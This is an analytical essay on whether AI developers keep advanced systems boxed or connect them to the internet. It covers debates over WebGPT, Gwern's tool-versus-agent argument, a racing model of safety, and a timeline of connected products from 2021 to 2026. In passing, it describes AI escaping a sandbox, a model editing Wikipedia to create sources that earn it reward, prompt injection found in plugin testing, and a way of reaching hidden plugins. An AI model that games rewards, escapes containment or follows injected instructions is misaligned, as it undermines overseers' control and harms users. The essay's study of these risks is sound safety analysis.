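Habryka described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", where reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding it for results. He did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous at its level of ability at the time, but he objected to the direction of the research, which he considered about the worst available in terms of immediate risk. He expected its main effect would be to lead more people to pursue it. He worried less about the model escaping than about what such training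 would teach it. An AI that learns on the live internet is rewarded for acting on its own initiative in a place where many of its actions have permanent side effects and supervisors struggle to follow what it does.

He also wrote that OpenAI's main job was to lead the field in doing the obvious things to keep AI safe, which he hoped would include boxing it. In his view, a laboratory that declined because the cost was rather high was showing the attitude he feared would lead to human extinction.

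Hilton had already considered this objection in an earlier post on truthful language models, which Habryka quoted. Hilton argued that more capable AI systems need less access to the outside world to cause harm by accident. Only severe restrictions would therefore make people much safer, and these would hinder research to a degree that is hard to justify. He favoured carefully assessing and monitoring each project. He also saw some benefit in running into problems early, while the stakes were low and laboratories could still develop the habit of looking for them. In the debate, he said he had pursued the project to explore truthfulness and ways of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check.

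Habryka argued that if even slight access would let a capable model do great harm, a developer should restrict access heavily, even if that inconveniences researchers. He also doubted that only severe restrictions help. Without web access, a model would find it harder to form an accurate picture of the outside world or learn ways of manipulating people, which would be useful even if the model was not fully isolated. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety improves gradually as channels close, which would make cutting off the web a worthwhile first step, or only when nearly every channel is shut, in which case that step would cause a lot of inconvenience for almost no benefit.

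Hilton acknowledged that there might be a period in which AI could cause serious damage but could not yet break out of a sandbox, and that bad habits developers formed earlier could make that period more dangerous, but he did not find this argument persuasive. Habryka answered that much alignment research depended on such a period, in which people would box AIs they did not fully trust and use them to help solve alignment. Hilton did suggest pausing before training models on tasks that require effects in the real world. By that standard, developers could train a model to read web pages but would pause before training one to make purchases.

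Christiano gave the most developed defence of connecting AI to the internet. He treated safety as a trade-off between how intelligent a model is and how much it can do, and he wanted "dumber models doing more useful things". He argued that withholding internet access makes a model slightly safer but much less useful, so the developer will want a more intelligent model to compensate. He believed most of the danger came from greater intelligence. He was chiefly worried about models that pursue their goals in ways people do not understand, or that behave well during training only because this serves some other aim. He thought browser access did little to create such models, and called it "weaksauce" compared with the other opportunities people would have to give an AI for it to be useful at all, including helping to improve AI itself.

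Christiano also thought that a norm against internet access could do harm. An AI capable enough to be dangerous online would probably be dangerous offline too, so a laboratory that relied on keeping it offline would be in an unstable position, where a single leak could be catastrophic. The norm would mainly change how capable an AI had to become before people noticed the danger. He compared it to insisting on plastic knives for an assistant who might stab you, and said he would rather nobody build such an assistant. He accepted the need for several layers of defence, and thought some forms of boxing, in the details of how developers set up training, made more sense than a ban on browsing.

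One participant objected that intelligence is not a single quantity. A developer might prefer an AI with expert knowledge of one task and very little knowledge of the wider world, and boxing is a way to control what it knows. This is a serious problem for Christiano's trade-off, which assumes that a more restricted model must be more intelligent to be equally useful. It is less serious for language models, which have already learned a great deal about the world from their training text.

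Christiano said he would see the matter very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, because he estimated that 4% to 5% of the company's research staff worked on the project. Christiano replied that he had meant direct risk, which came overwhelmingly from training more intelligent models and releasing them to the public. If they also counted indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, he would move closer to Habryka's approach. He granted that publishing WebGPT might have been harmful on balance, because an impressive demonstration could draw more people into the field, but he did not think it had been.

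Christiano, a moderate, wrote that having powerful AI systems without deploying them to do what they are capable of was "a very short-term kind of situation", and not a particularly desirable one. This is close to the forecast itself, though he did not think it foolish for developers to end the isolation. His view did not rest on great trust in OpenAI. He had told the WebGPT team early on that he found the case for danger weak, and he believed that a stronger case would probably have stopped the project, but he feared that in other cases OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things despite good arguments against them.

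Habryka said that, from talking to people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, he believed the laboratories were counting on boxing, or something like it, to keep control of systems they had not fully aligned. This baffled Shah, who had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who seemed interested in extensive boxing, though he admitted that he did not know those companies' staff very well. A small minority at DeepMind thought about it, but he doubted that even they saw it as a major part of the plan.

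Habryka pointed to a new OpenAI post on alignment, which proposed using AI to help with alignment research and said that models would not need unrestricted internet access for this work. Shah guessed that the laboratories instead intended to keep a system boxed during training, so that it would turn out aligned, and to connect it when they deployed it. The OpenAI post is the closest the exchange comes to a laboratory saying that it might restrict an advanced system, but it covered only what alignment research would require and made no promise about the company's other models. If Shah was right, the version of the forecast about test environments would fail, while the version about everyday products would come true.

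Habryka also recalled, while warning that he might be misremembering, that the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested boxing competing AIs without lasting memory and using them to make progress on alignment. Christiano answered that such schemes would rely mainly on the other AI systems, rather than the box, to prevent a revolt. If Habryka remembered correctly, Shulman had described a way to use AI safely, but the exchange doesn't show whether he also expected companies to adopt it.

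Expectations about whether developers would connect their AI did not divide neatly between pessimists and everyone else. Christiano and Hilton openly defended connection, and Shah saw little interest in isolation at the places where it would have mattered most. The participant most worried about WebGPT, meanwhile, believed that laboratories would rely on boxing later. OpenAI had already given a model a browser, so people explaining or criticising that decision had an obvious reason to expect more like it.

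### A supporter of boxing changes his mind

In a February 2023 post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote that he had long been more optimistic than most people on LessWrong about boxing, or keeping an AI isolated. He thought a box could prevent an AGI from rapidly improving itself and let people test alignment methods on it repeatedly. He argued that even a superintelligence would not be omniscient, and that the less it knew about its keepers' layers of independent safeguards, the harder it would be for it to defeat them all at once.

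He then gave up on the idea because he no longer believed that people would use boxing well, or even try to, rather than because of any technical argument. Microsoft and OpenAI had put what looked like OpenAI's newest model into Bing, and free software already let anyone with a few graphics processors and an openly available language model add tools and web access. Competition between the companies was well established. He wrote that one would hope a sensible species would not rush to give a powerful and poorly understood AGI direct access to the internet, but he now expected that whoever built AGI would connect it at once by default, probably while still training it.

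Millidge's reversal is unusually clear evidence because he changed his mind about developers but not about boxing. He still thought that a good box might hold, so his new position is the forecast alone, without the claim that confinement must fail. A plan that depends on boxing assumes that somebody will carry it out, and Millidge had evidently taken this for granted until Bing led him to examine it. Other supporters of boxing may have made the same assumption without writing it down, which would explain why the pessimists remember so many opponents but few of those opponents left a quotable prediction.

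For ordinary products, his reversal came after the fact, so it does not count as predicting Bing. His expectation about training was still unresolved in February 2023, and it went further than Shah's guess that laboratories would keep systems boxed until deployment.

### The camps

The smallest camp on record is the people who expected developers to keep advanced AI isolated. LeCun expects them to isolate very powerful systems during testing, and Millidge expected isolation, at least by implication, until February 2023. The sceptics that Yudkowsky and Soares remember would be the camp's core members if anyone could identify them. Karnofsky is a borderline member, because he expected people to keep taking the actions themselves but did not object to a connected tool. Pinker and Tyson expected developers to stay in control, a broader expectation that does not require isolation.

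A second camp took the risk of catastrophe seriously but still expected, and accepted, that developers would connect advanced AI to the outside world. Christiano is the clearest example, and he gave his reasons before the first mass-market chatbot with web search appeared. Hilton also belongs to this camp, though he had a reservation about tasks with real-world effects. Shah's remarks as an observer of the laboratories put him close to it, but he said more about what their staff believed than about what he wanted them to do.

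Sotala, the LessWrong commenter of December 2021, and Millidge, writing after Bing, were among those who expected developers to connect advanced AI and feared the result. Habryka shared their fear, but he expected connection only until the systems became dangerous, when he thought the laboratories would fall back on boxing. Yudkowsky's position is less clear than his later remarks suggest. He feared what a connected AI could do, but in his best-known writing before 2023 he did not forecast whether developers would connect one.

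## Why developers were expected to connect their systems

Most people who expected developers to connect advanced AI reasoned from incentives, as Sotala did. A forecast about developers in general has to be based on pressures that affect careful companies as well as reckless ones.

### A sealed AI does no work

The objection that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless can also support the forecast. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with computers buried in a dozen metres of concrete. They add that developers are building advanced AI because they want large effects on the world, such as new medicines and technology. Developers with that aim would not leave the AI sealed, so they will open at least one channel to the outside world.

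Both premises are hard to dispute, but they support a weaker conclusion than the forecast. An oracle that answers typed questions has an open channel, and it might help to cure cancer without internet access. To show that developers would open many channels, the argument also needs the premise that each extra channel adds enough value to be worth opening.

Schneier on Security's *Nervous About ChatGPT?* gives an everyday example of that extra value. A language model could recommend pizza toppings and draft what to say to the restaurant, but most AI tools could not place the order. Given the user's past conversations, a calorie calculator, a database of menus and a digital wallet, a model could work out that the user wants to lose weight, find a suitable restaurant and order the meal. Each addition saves the user a step but also gives the model access to stored memory, outside software or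 money.

Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an AI is more profitable if it can read its user's email and browse the web. How much more profitable depends on the task. A sealed system could write out a mathematical proof with little loss of value, but it would be almost no use for booking travel. The profit argument therefore gives more reason to expect developers to connect assistants sold to the public than systems that do research.

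### Gwern on tools and agents

Gwern makes the fullest case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay responding to Karnofsky's proposal of tool AI. The pressure he describes comes mainly from users and markets, not from any desire in the software. He argues that agents act better than tools, which makes them worth more money, and also learn better, which makes them more intelligent.

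His economic argument is about bottlenecks. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slowest step ends up taking nearly all the time. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program improves, its owner loses more by waiting for the person and has more reason to remove them from the process.

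People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose from moves the program proposed. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games because the opposing program could exploit them. Chess favours his argument because the result of a game is clear and a mistake loses only the game. Where a mistake could be ruinous and the program's judgement is unproven, a human check may be worth the delay.

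Companies talk as though they accept the economic argument. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around agents.

Gwern considered his argument about learning the more important one. An agent can choose which data to study and how much computation to spend on each problem. He cites a result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples cuts the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. For instance, to find the boundary between two categories on a scale to within a thousandth of the scale's length, a program needs about a thousand random examples. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range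 every time, so it needs about ten.

Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that first learned to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman strength and let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

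The argument about learning only partly supports the forecast, because much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the machine, such as deciding which part of an input to look at again or which stored examples to study. AlphaGo could have played itself on an offline computer. A developer could therefore get many of these gains while keeping the system isolated, and would need a connection only for things like searching the web for informative data or learning from users' reactions. Modern language models also gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, which is closer to how Gwern's tools learn than to how his agents do. A 2019 work by Drexler, which Gwern's essay links to, argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

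Gwern later said that his prediction had come true. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology*, which endorses his essay, objected that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency", which alignment theorists had not predicted. Gwern replied that in June 2020 someone had taken only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. He wrote that models such as Google's LaMDA had then been given live internet access, followed by hundreds of plugins for OpenAI's models, "exactly as predicted". The reader answered that the models used tools when people supplied them but showed no drive to change the world and were not trying to escape confinement.

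Gwern and the reader can both be right. Gwern used an economic argument to predict what people would do with a model, and people had indeed connected models to tools. The reader was asking what the models would do unprompted. Gwern was judging his own forecast, and he has revised the essay over the years, so its current wording is a poor guide to what he first wrote. But at least one other reader agreed with him. In the discussion of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, that reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

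### Competition between developers

A developer that would prefer to wait may still connect its system if it expects a rival to go first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure mathematically, with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

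A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because the prize has value only if the AI works. The cut also makes the team's victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when the safety level is μ/(en).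 If μ is at least as large as en, every team keeps full safety.

The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

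In these cases, adding teams or enmity never lowers the risk and usually raises it. Information about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close. However, if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

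A racing team might drop isolation as a precaution, but the model applies only if isolation slows the team down. It might do so if connected systems learn faster or earn money that pays for more research. The model also has a single prize and no customers, whereas real companies compete through successive releases. As the zeros in the table show, competition does not always destroy precautions in the model. Even two bitter rivals keep full safety when neither knows its position in the race. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that teams might need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

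A developer that holds back faces a similar difficulty from its customers, who can turn its model into an agent themselves. In *On AutoGPT*, a blog post about a free program that does this, Zvi welcomed the early experiments because he wanted to avoid an "agent overhang", in which agents arrive suddenly once the underlying models have become much stronger. A company that expects its customers to build the agent anyway gains less safety by refusing to build one, and it still gives up the revenue.

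### One firm's decision

Suppose a firm gains an amount b by connecting its system, but connecting also has a probability p of causing harm that costs L in total. The firm bears a share s of that cost through damages, lost customers or harm to its own business. If the firm cares only about its average profit, it connects when b is greater than s × p × L.

Suppose connecting a system is worth $2 billion to a firm (b) but has a 5% chance (p) of causing $100 billion in losses (L), of which the firm would bear 10% (s). The firm's expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it connects the system and expects to come out $1.5 billion ahead. Society's expected loss, including the firm's share, is $5 billion. If only the firm gains from the connection, society is $3 billion worse off on average.

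The firm's own expected loss reaches $2 billion when p is 20%. Above that point, it would isolate the system out of self-interest alone. Society would want the system isolated at any probability above 2%, so between 2% and 20% the firm makes the wrong choice for everyone else.

Incentives alone therefore explain why firms connect products they consider almost harmless, which is the everyday-product version of the forecast. But the same incentives would lead a firm to return to isolation once it saw enough danger to itself. A forecast that firms will connect even the systems they call dangerous needs a further reason.

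The firm may misjudge p. If the true probability is 30%, connecting costs the firm $3 billion on average and is a mistake even by its own standards. But a firm that puts the probability at 10% expects to lose only $1 billion and goes ahead. This error is easy to make when earlier systems caused no trouble and the people estimating the risk stand to profit from a low estimate.

The gain from connecting a model may also grow with the danger. A model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable to network defenders for the same reason it is dangerous in the hands of attackers. If the probability of a loss, p, rises to 25% but the gain, b, doubles to $4 billion, the firm still connects because its expected loss of $2.5 billion is smaller than the gain.

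Rivals can have the same effect. Suppose isolating the system would also lose the firm $3 billion of existing business to a competitor with a connected product. Connecting would then be worth $5 billion to the firm, and the firm would choose isolation only if p exceeded 50%.

A real firm can also choose something between full connection and complete isolation. It can close one channel, monitor the system more closely or sell it to fewer customers, and any of these may reduce p while preserving most of b. A firm approaching its limit would probably try such measures before disconnecting the system entirely. Only evidence of how firms handle models they call dangerous can establish how strong these pressures are in practice.

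### Pressures towards isolation

Gwern acknowledged that legal regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, and worry about failures that hit many systems at once, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, might slow or even stop the adoption of agents in places. But he thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there.

Liability law raises s, the firm's share of the harm. If the firm in the example bore half the harm instead of a tenth, its expected loss at p = 5% would be $2.5 billion and it would isolate the system. If it bore all the harm, its limit would fall to 2%, the same as society's. But no firm can pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Victims may also struggle to prove which system caused the damage.

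Security gives firms a more direct reason for caution, because a hijacked system with a company's passwords can harm the company itself. This should make firms more careful with the systems their own staff use than with products whose failures mainly harm people outside the company. Concern for reputation matters when customers can see a failure and trace it to its source, but it does little to prevent harm that builds up slowly or that nobody connects with the product.

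Regulators can require firms to isolate a system until it has passed certain tests. The same rule can apply to competitors, so that a careful firm need not fear losing business to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements between teams could have a similar effect by moving them away from the Nash equilibrium.

Most of these forces push firms to reduce harm but don't require them to isolate their systems. A company can often satisfy its lawyers, insurers and customers with monitoring and access limits, and will usually prefer these measures if they cost less than isolation.

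### What agents might be worth

The gain from agents, b in the example, may be very large for a whole economy. Sytsma (2025) tried to put numbers on the dispute between supporters of tool AI, such as Tegmark, and Gwern, whose essay he cites as 2019. His study for the American research organisation RAND, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work on their own and multiply as computing power gets cheaper.

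Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. The median difference in annual growth was 2.6 percentage points, compared with a mean of 3.8. In about 2% of the runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

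Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of this result follows largely from his assumptions. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes that limit. He also assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, that the transition causes no disruption, and that safety and alignment are already solved, so his estimate of the gain from agents doesn't account for the danger.

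Sytsma then estimated that Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output to make up for its slower growth. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He calls this a relatively modest threshold. For example, if a catastrophe cost the equivalent of a hundred years of output, Tool World would meet even the higher figure by reducing the probability of that catastrophe by less than three percentage points. However, the comparison stops in 2045, and the cost of forgoing agents would probably keep growing after that.

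A government might make that comparison, but a single company would not, because it collects only part of the gain and bears only part of the loss. Sytsma also estimated that enabling AI agents to start replicating themselves one year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's output, so delay could look costly to anyone who assumes the agents will be safe. His study does not measure the value of an internet connection. Tool World's AI helps people review research and write code, and nothing in the model keeps it offline, so the gap between the two worlds comes from letting AI replace workers, not from connecting it to the internet.

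## What developers released, 2021 to 2026

The forecast came true for everyday products. By the middle of 2025, the leading American developers were selling general-purpose systems that could read the live web, operate other software and run code. Companies usually released each capability with restrictions and relaxed them later, sometimes within weeks and sometimes after a couple of years.

The table lists eleven of these steps. Its last column compares each release date with the date the public first learned of the underlying model.

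| Release | Date | Channel opened | Limits kept | Time since the model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (research prototype) | December 2021 | Live web search and links | No forms; a short list of commands | GPT-3: about 18 months |
| Bing chat | February 2023 | Microsoft's search index | Stored copies of pages only | GPT-4: about a month before its announcement |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | Live web, code execution, outside services | Read-only browser; offline code sandbox; few users at first | GPT-4: nine days |
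| AutoGPT (independent free program) | End of March 2023 | Web and files, in a repeating loop | User approved each step unless they switched this off | GPT-4: about two weeks |
| Claude computer use | October 2024 | Screen, mouse and keyboard of a computer | Test version for programmers, who supplied the computer | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet: same day |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | Any tool with a suitable connector | Users and product makers choose the tools | Not tied to one model |
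| Operator | January 2025 | A browser that can click, type and fill in forms | User took over to enter passwords and payment details | Its own version of GPT-4o: same day |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Files and commands on the user's computer | User approves each action by default | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: same day |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 | Code execution on OpenAI's computers | No internet during tasks | o3: one month |
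| Codex internet option | 3 June 2025 | Internet during tasks | Off by default; user chooses the sites | o3: seven weeks |
| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code | 14 August 2026 | No new channel; removes routine approval | A program blocks actions it classes as risky | Not tied to one model |

The delay between announcing a model and connecting it shrank from about eighteen months for GPT-3 to nothing for several later models. One reason is that developers began training models to use particular tools before release, so the model and the tool were ready together. The delay doesn't include private testing. OpenAI's staff had worked with GPT-4 for months before announcing it, so the company had more time to think about plugins than the nine days the public had known about the model.

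When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, almost a year after WebGPT, the chatbot was sealed and could only produce text. Within four months, Microsoft and OpenAI both offered connected chatbots. Sealed chatbots therefore remained the norm for a little over a year after WebGPT showed that a connected one could work, well short of the several years that would have counted against the forecast.

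### WebGPT's short list of commands

WebGPT, the model behind the 2022 debate on LessWrong, used a text-only browser. At each step it received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details. It then had to reply with one command: search with Bing, click a link, find text on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or finish. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded.

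Nakano and colleagues tested their models on questions from a Reddit forum. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-rated answers 69% of the time. A developer could therefore get much of the web's benefit for answering questions without letting the model fill in forms.

Nakano and colleagues explained why letting a model submit web forms would be dangerous. The model might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, a model that happened to try it during reinforcement learning and earned a reward would become more likely to do it again.

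OpenAI's researchers judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links. Citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*, they wrote that a capable enough system might use even those abilities to gain wider access, but that WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that following links can have side effects and said it was working on internal safeguards, since the risk would grow as models became more capable.

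The best WebGPT model learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning. It produced up to 64 answers to each question, and a second model picked the best one. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought little benefit. Nakano and colleagues did train other versions with reinforcement learning on the live web, so Habryka's description of the project as reinforcement learning on the internet was fair.

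The WebGPT paper proposed that as models become more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training. It added that developers might set traps, called tripwire tests, to catch early any model that exploits its access. This is one of the few places where a developer stated a condition for connecting future models, but the paper did not specify what would count as proof. Outsiders therefore had no standard for checking OpenAI's decision to give GPT-4 a browser fifteen months later.

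### Bing's stored pages

Bing's chatbot, which convinced Millidge that developers would not bother with boxing, had more limited internet access than WebGPT. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison quoted an explanation by Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive responsible for Bing. If a user pasted in a web address, the chatbot read the most recent copy of the page in Microsoft's search index without contacting the site ("No live HTTP requests"). If the index had no copy, the chatbot searched for the words in the address.

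When WebGPT, which OpenAI described in 2021, clicked a link, the request reached someone else's server, where even a simple visit can occasionally change something. Bing's chatbot read copies of web pages that Microsoft had already made, so it gave less reason to worry about what an AI could do to the outside world. Describing the chatbot as "connected to the internet" was an overstatement if it meant that the chatbot could act there.

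The description was accurate about what the chatbot could learn. It could find recent text by strangers, including text about itself, and it gave its answers to many people. Chalmers's leakproof design would have forbidden both. Bing's chatbot therefore supports a modest form of the forecast, in which a developer lets an AI read outside text, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft had given an AI freedom to act. Parakhin's account is only Microsoft's description of its own product in March 2023, and it covers how the chatbot handled web addresses, not the whole system.

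Users could not tell from a chatbot's answers what it could reach. Willison gave ChatGPT, which had no web access at the time, four made-up addresses for news articles. It declined to summarise three of them, saying that two looked fictional and one was dated in the future. For the fourth it produced a convincing summary of an article that did not exist. Willison wrote that he was nearly fooled, despite having used ChatGPT since its launch. Reports from early 2023 of what a chatbot could reach are weak evidence unless they come from someone who checked.

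The order of events still favours the forecast. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023), GPT-4 powered the new Bing. Microsoft released the model to the public with a search index attached about a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4 and offered it as an isolated chatbot. The companies therefore connected the model to search before seeing how the public used the isolated version.

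### ChatGPT plugins

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes two that the company ran itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, along with twelve from other organisations, including the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the messaging service Slack. OpenAI also published code for a plugin that searched a user's or company's own documents.

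OpenAI limited what its own two plugins, a web browser and a code interpreter, could do. The browser could send only GET requests, so it could not submit a form. It ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may fetch. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI conceded that this made the interpreter less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

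ChatGPT's own browser could not fill in forms, but an outside plugin could let ChatGPT write to a user's accounts. OpenAI presented outside plugins as a "safety-first" way of connecting its models to the world, because each one offered a defined set of operations and users chose which plugins to switch on. But one of the first twelve came from Zapier, a company that links other companies' software. *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), a newsletter, reported that this plugin gave ChatGPT access to more than 50,000 actions in over 5,000 applications, including actions that changed or added data.

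OpenAI justified the release by saying that plugins could supply information that was too recent, too personal or too specialised for the training data, reduce the chatbot's factual errors, and let people check its sources. It said users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch. It also argued that releasing them gradually, starting with a small group from a waiting list, would let it study their risks in real use.

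Testers inside and outside OpenAI found that, without safeguards, someone could use plugins to send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse information sent to the plugin. They also demonstrated prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as a web page, and the system follows them. OpenAI still went ahead with connecting the model to plugins, but said it had used these findings to design restrictions and to decide on a gradual release.

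The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected plugins to be very useful but was alarmed by them. He wrote that direct internet access and connections to other services looked like the least safe option available. He thought the testers had found many problems but had been looking for the wrong kind. He accepted that an offline sandbox was a real restriction but said a user could get around it by turning on a different plugin, and he wondered how long the rule about GET requests would last. He also passed on a report that people could find and use more than eighty unannounced plugins by removing one parameter from a request, because the only checks ran on the user's computer.

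He then raised a serious objection to his own complaint. OpenAI already sold access to its models through an API, so customers could make such connections themselves. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the API had already created that danger, and plugins only saved people some effort.

Mowshowitz thought plugins might still add risk in four ways. People who could not program would be able to use connected models, developers would have more reason to build connections, and everyone might get into bad habits. OpenAI could also train the model to use plugins well, which its customers could not do. He added this last point after a reader objected that he had overlooked it. A blog post about the software company Wolfram's plugin said that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT when to call on outside help. Mowshowitz then accepted that plugins were substantially better than anything a customer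 could improvise, though he still doubted that they were a fundamental change.

The API argument makes plugins look less reckless, but it also strengthens the forecast. It implies that a developer opens most of the channels as soon as it lets outside programmers use a model, whatever it decides about its own products. AutoGPT, for example, appeared a week after the plugin announcement and needed no plugin from OpenAI. It used the API to run GPT-4 in a loop, in which the model broke a goal into tasks and worked through them.

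The limit on the browser lasted longer than Mowshowitz's question suggested it would. OpenAI released Operator, its first product for filling in forms on ordinary websites, 22 months after the plugins. Caution may explain some of that delay, but the models of 2023 were also poor at operating websites, so OpenAI had little to sell. The dates alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

The plugins with the widest reach also attracted little demand at first. Willison (2023) noted in June that Altman had reportedly said plugins did not yet have a proven market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not found an outside plugin he kept using. Customers evidently wanted these two restricted tools more than an assistant that could act in thousands of applications. Gwern's economic argument implies that customers will want systems that act, but in 2023 the systems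 were not yet good enough to create much demand.

### Codex and the internet switch

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is the clearest case of a developer starting with isolation and later offering an option to loosen it. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 16 May 2025) describes an agent that could edit files, run commands and test its own work for up to half an hour per task. Each task ran in a separate container, a kind of sandbox, on OpenAI's computers. The agent could not reach websites, APIs or other services while it worked.

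OpenAI's *Codex system card* explains how this was practical. Most software depends on packages that programmers download from the internet. Before the agent started, OpenAI's system loaded the user's code, installed the packages the user had listed, and then cut the internet connection. This gave the agent many of the benefits of internet access without letting it choose what to download or send anything out.

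On 3 June, eighteen days after the launch, OpenAI let users give Codex internet access during tasks. Access was off by default. Users had to enable it for each environment and could restrict it to particular sites, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. With it, the agent could install packages it turned out to need, upgrade old ones and run tests that relied on outside services.

Eighteen days of use are unlikely to have settled any important safety question, so OpenAI had probably planned before the launch to let users turn on internet access. But the agent was still offline by default, and many people never change a default. Without figures on how many users turned the internet on, it is unclear whether connection was widespread or most tasks stayed offline.

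A month before the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI had released Codex CLI, a free program that runs a coding agent in a terminal on the user's own computer. The user, rather than OpenAI, decides much of what that agent can access, so programmers who found the sealed cloud version inconvenient already had an alternative from the same company.

With the plugins of 2023, ChatGPT could browse the live web and run code, but OpenAI kept the two apart by running the code in an offline sandbox. Codex with its internet option could write a program, run it and let it contact outside machines. The code interpreter therefore fulfilled the forecast only in part, while Codex after 3 June fulfilled it completely.

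### What the makers of thirty agents disclose

Individual releases might be unrepresentative, so surveys of many products are a useful check. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued agents that people were already using. It found that developers published a lot about what their agents could do but little about safety. A second edition covers fewer agents in more depth.

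*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own and be able to change things on a computer. It also had to be publicly available and either popular or made by a significant company. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour.

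Twenty-four of the 30 agents launched, or gained major new abilities to act, in 2024 or 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A company can build one MCP connector for its service and offer it to any agent that supports the standard, so developers no longer have to build each connection separately.

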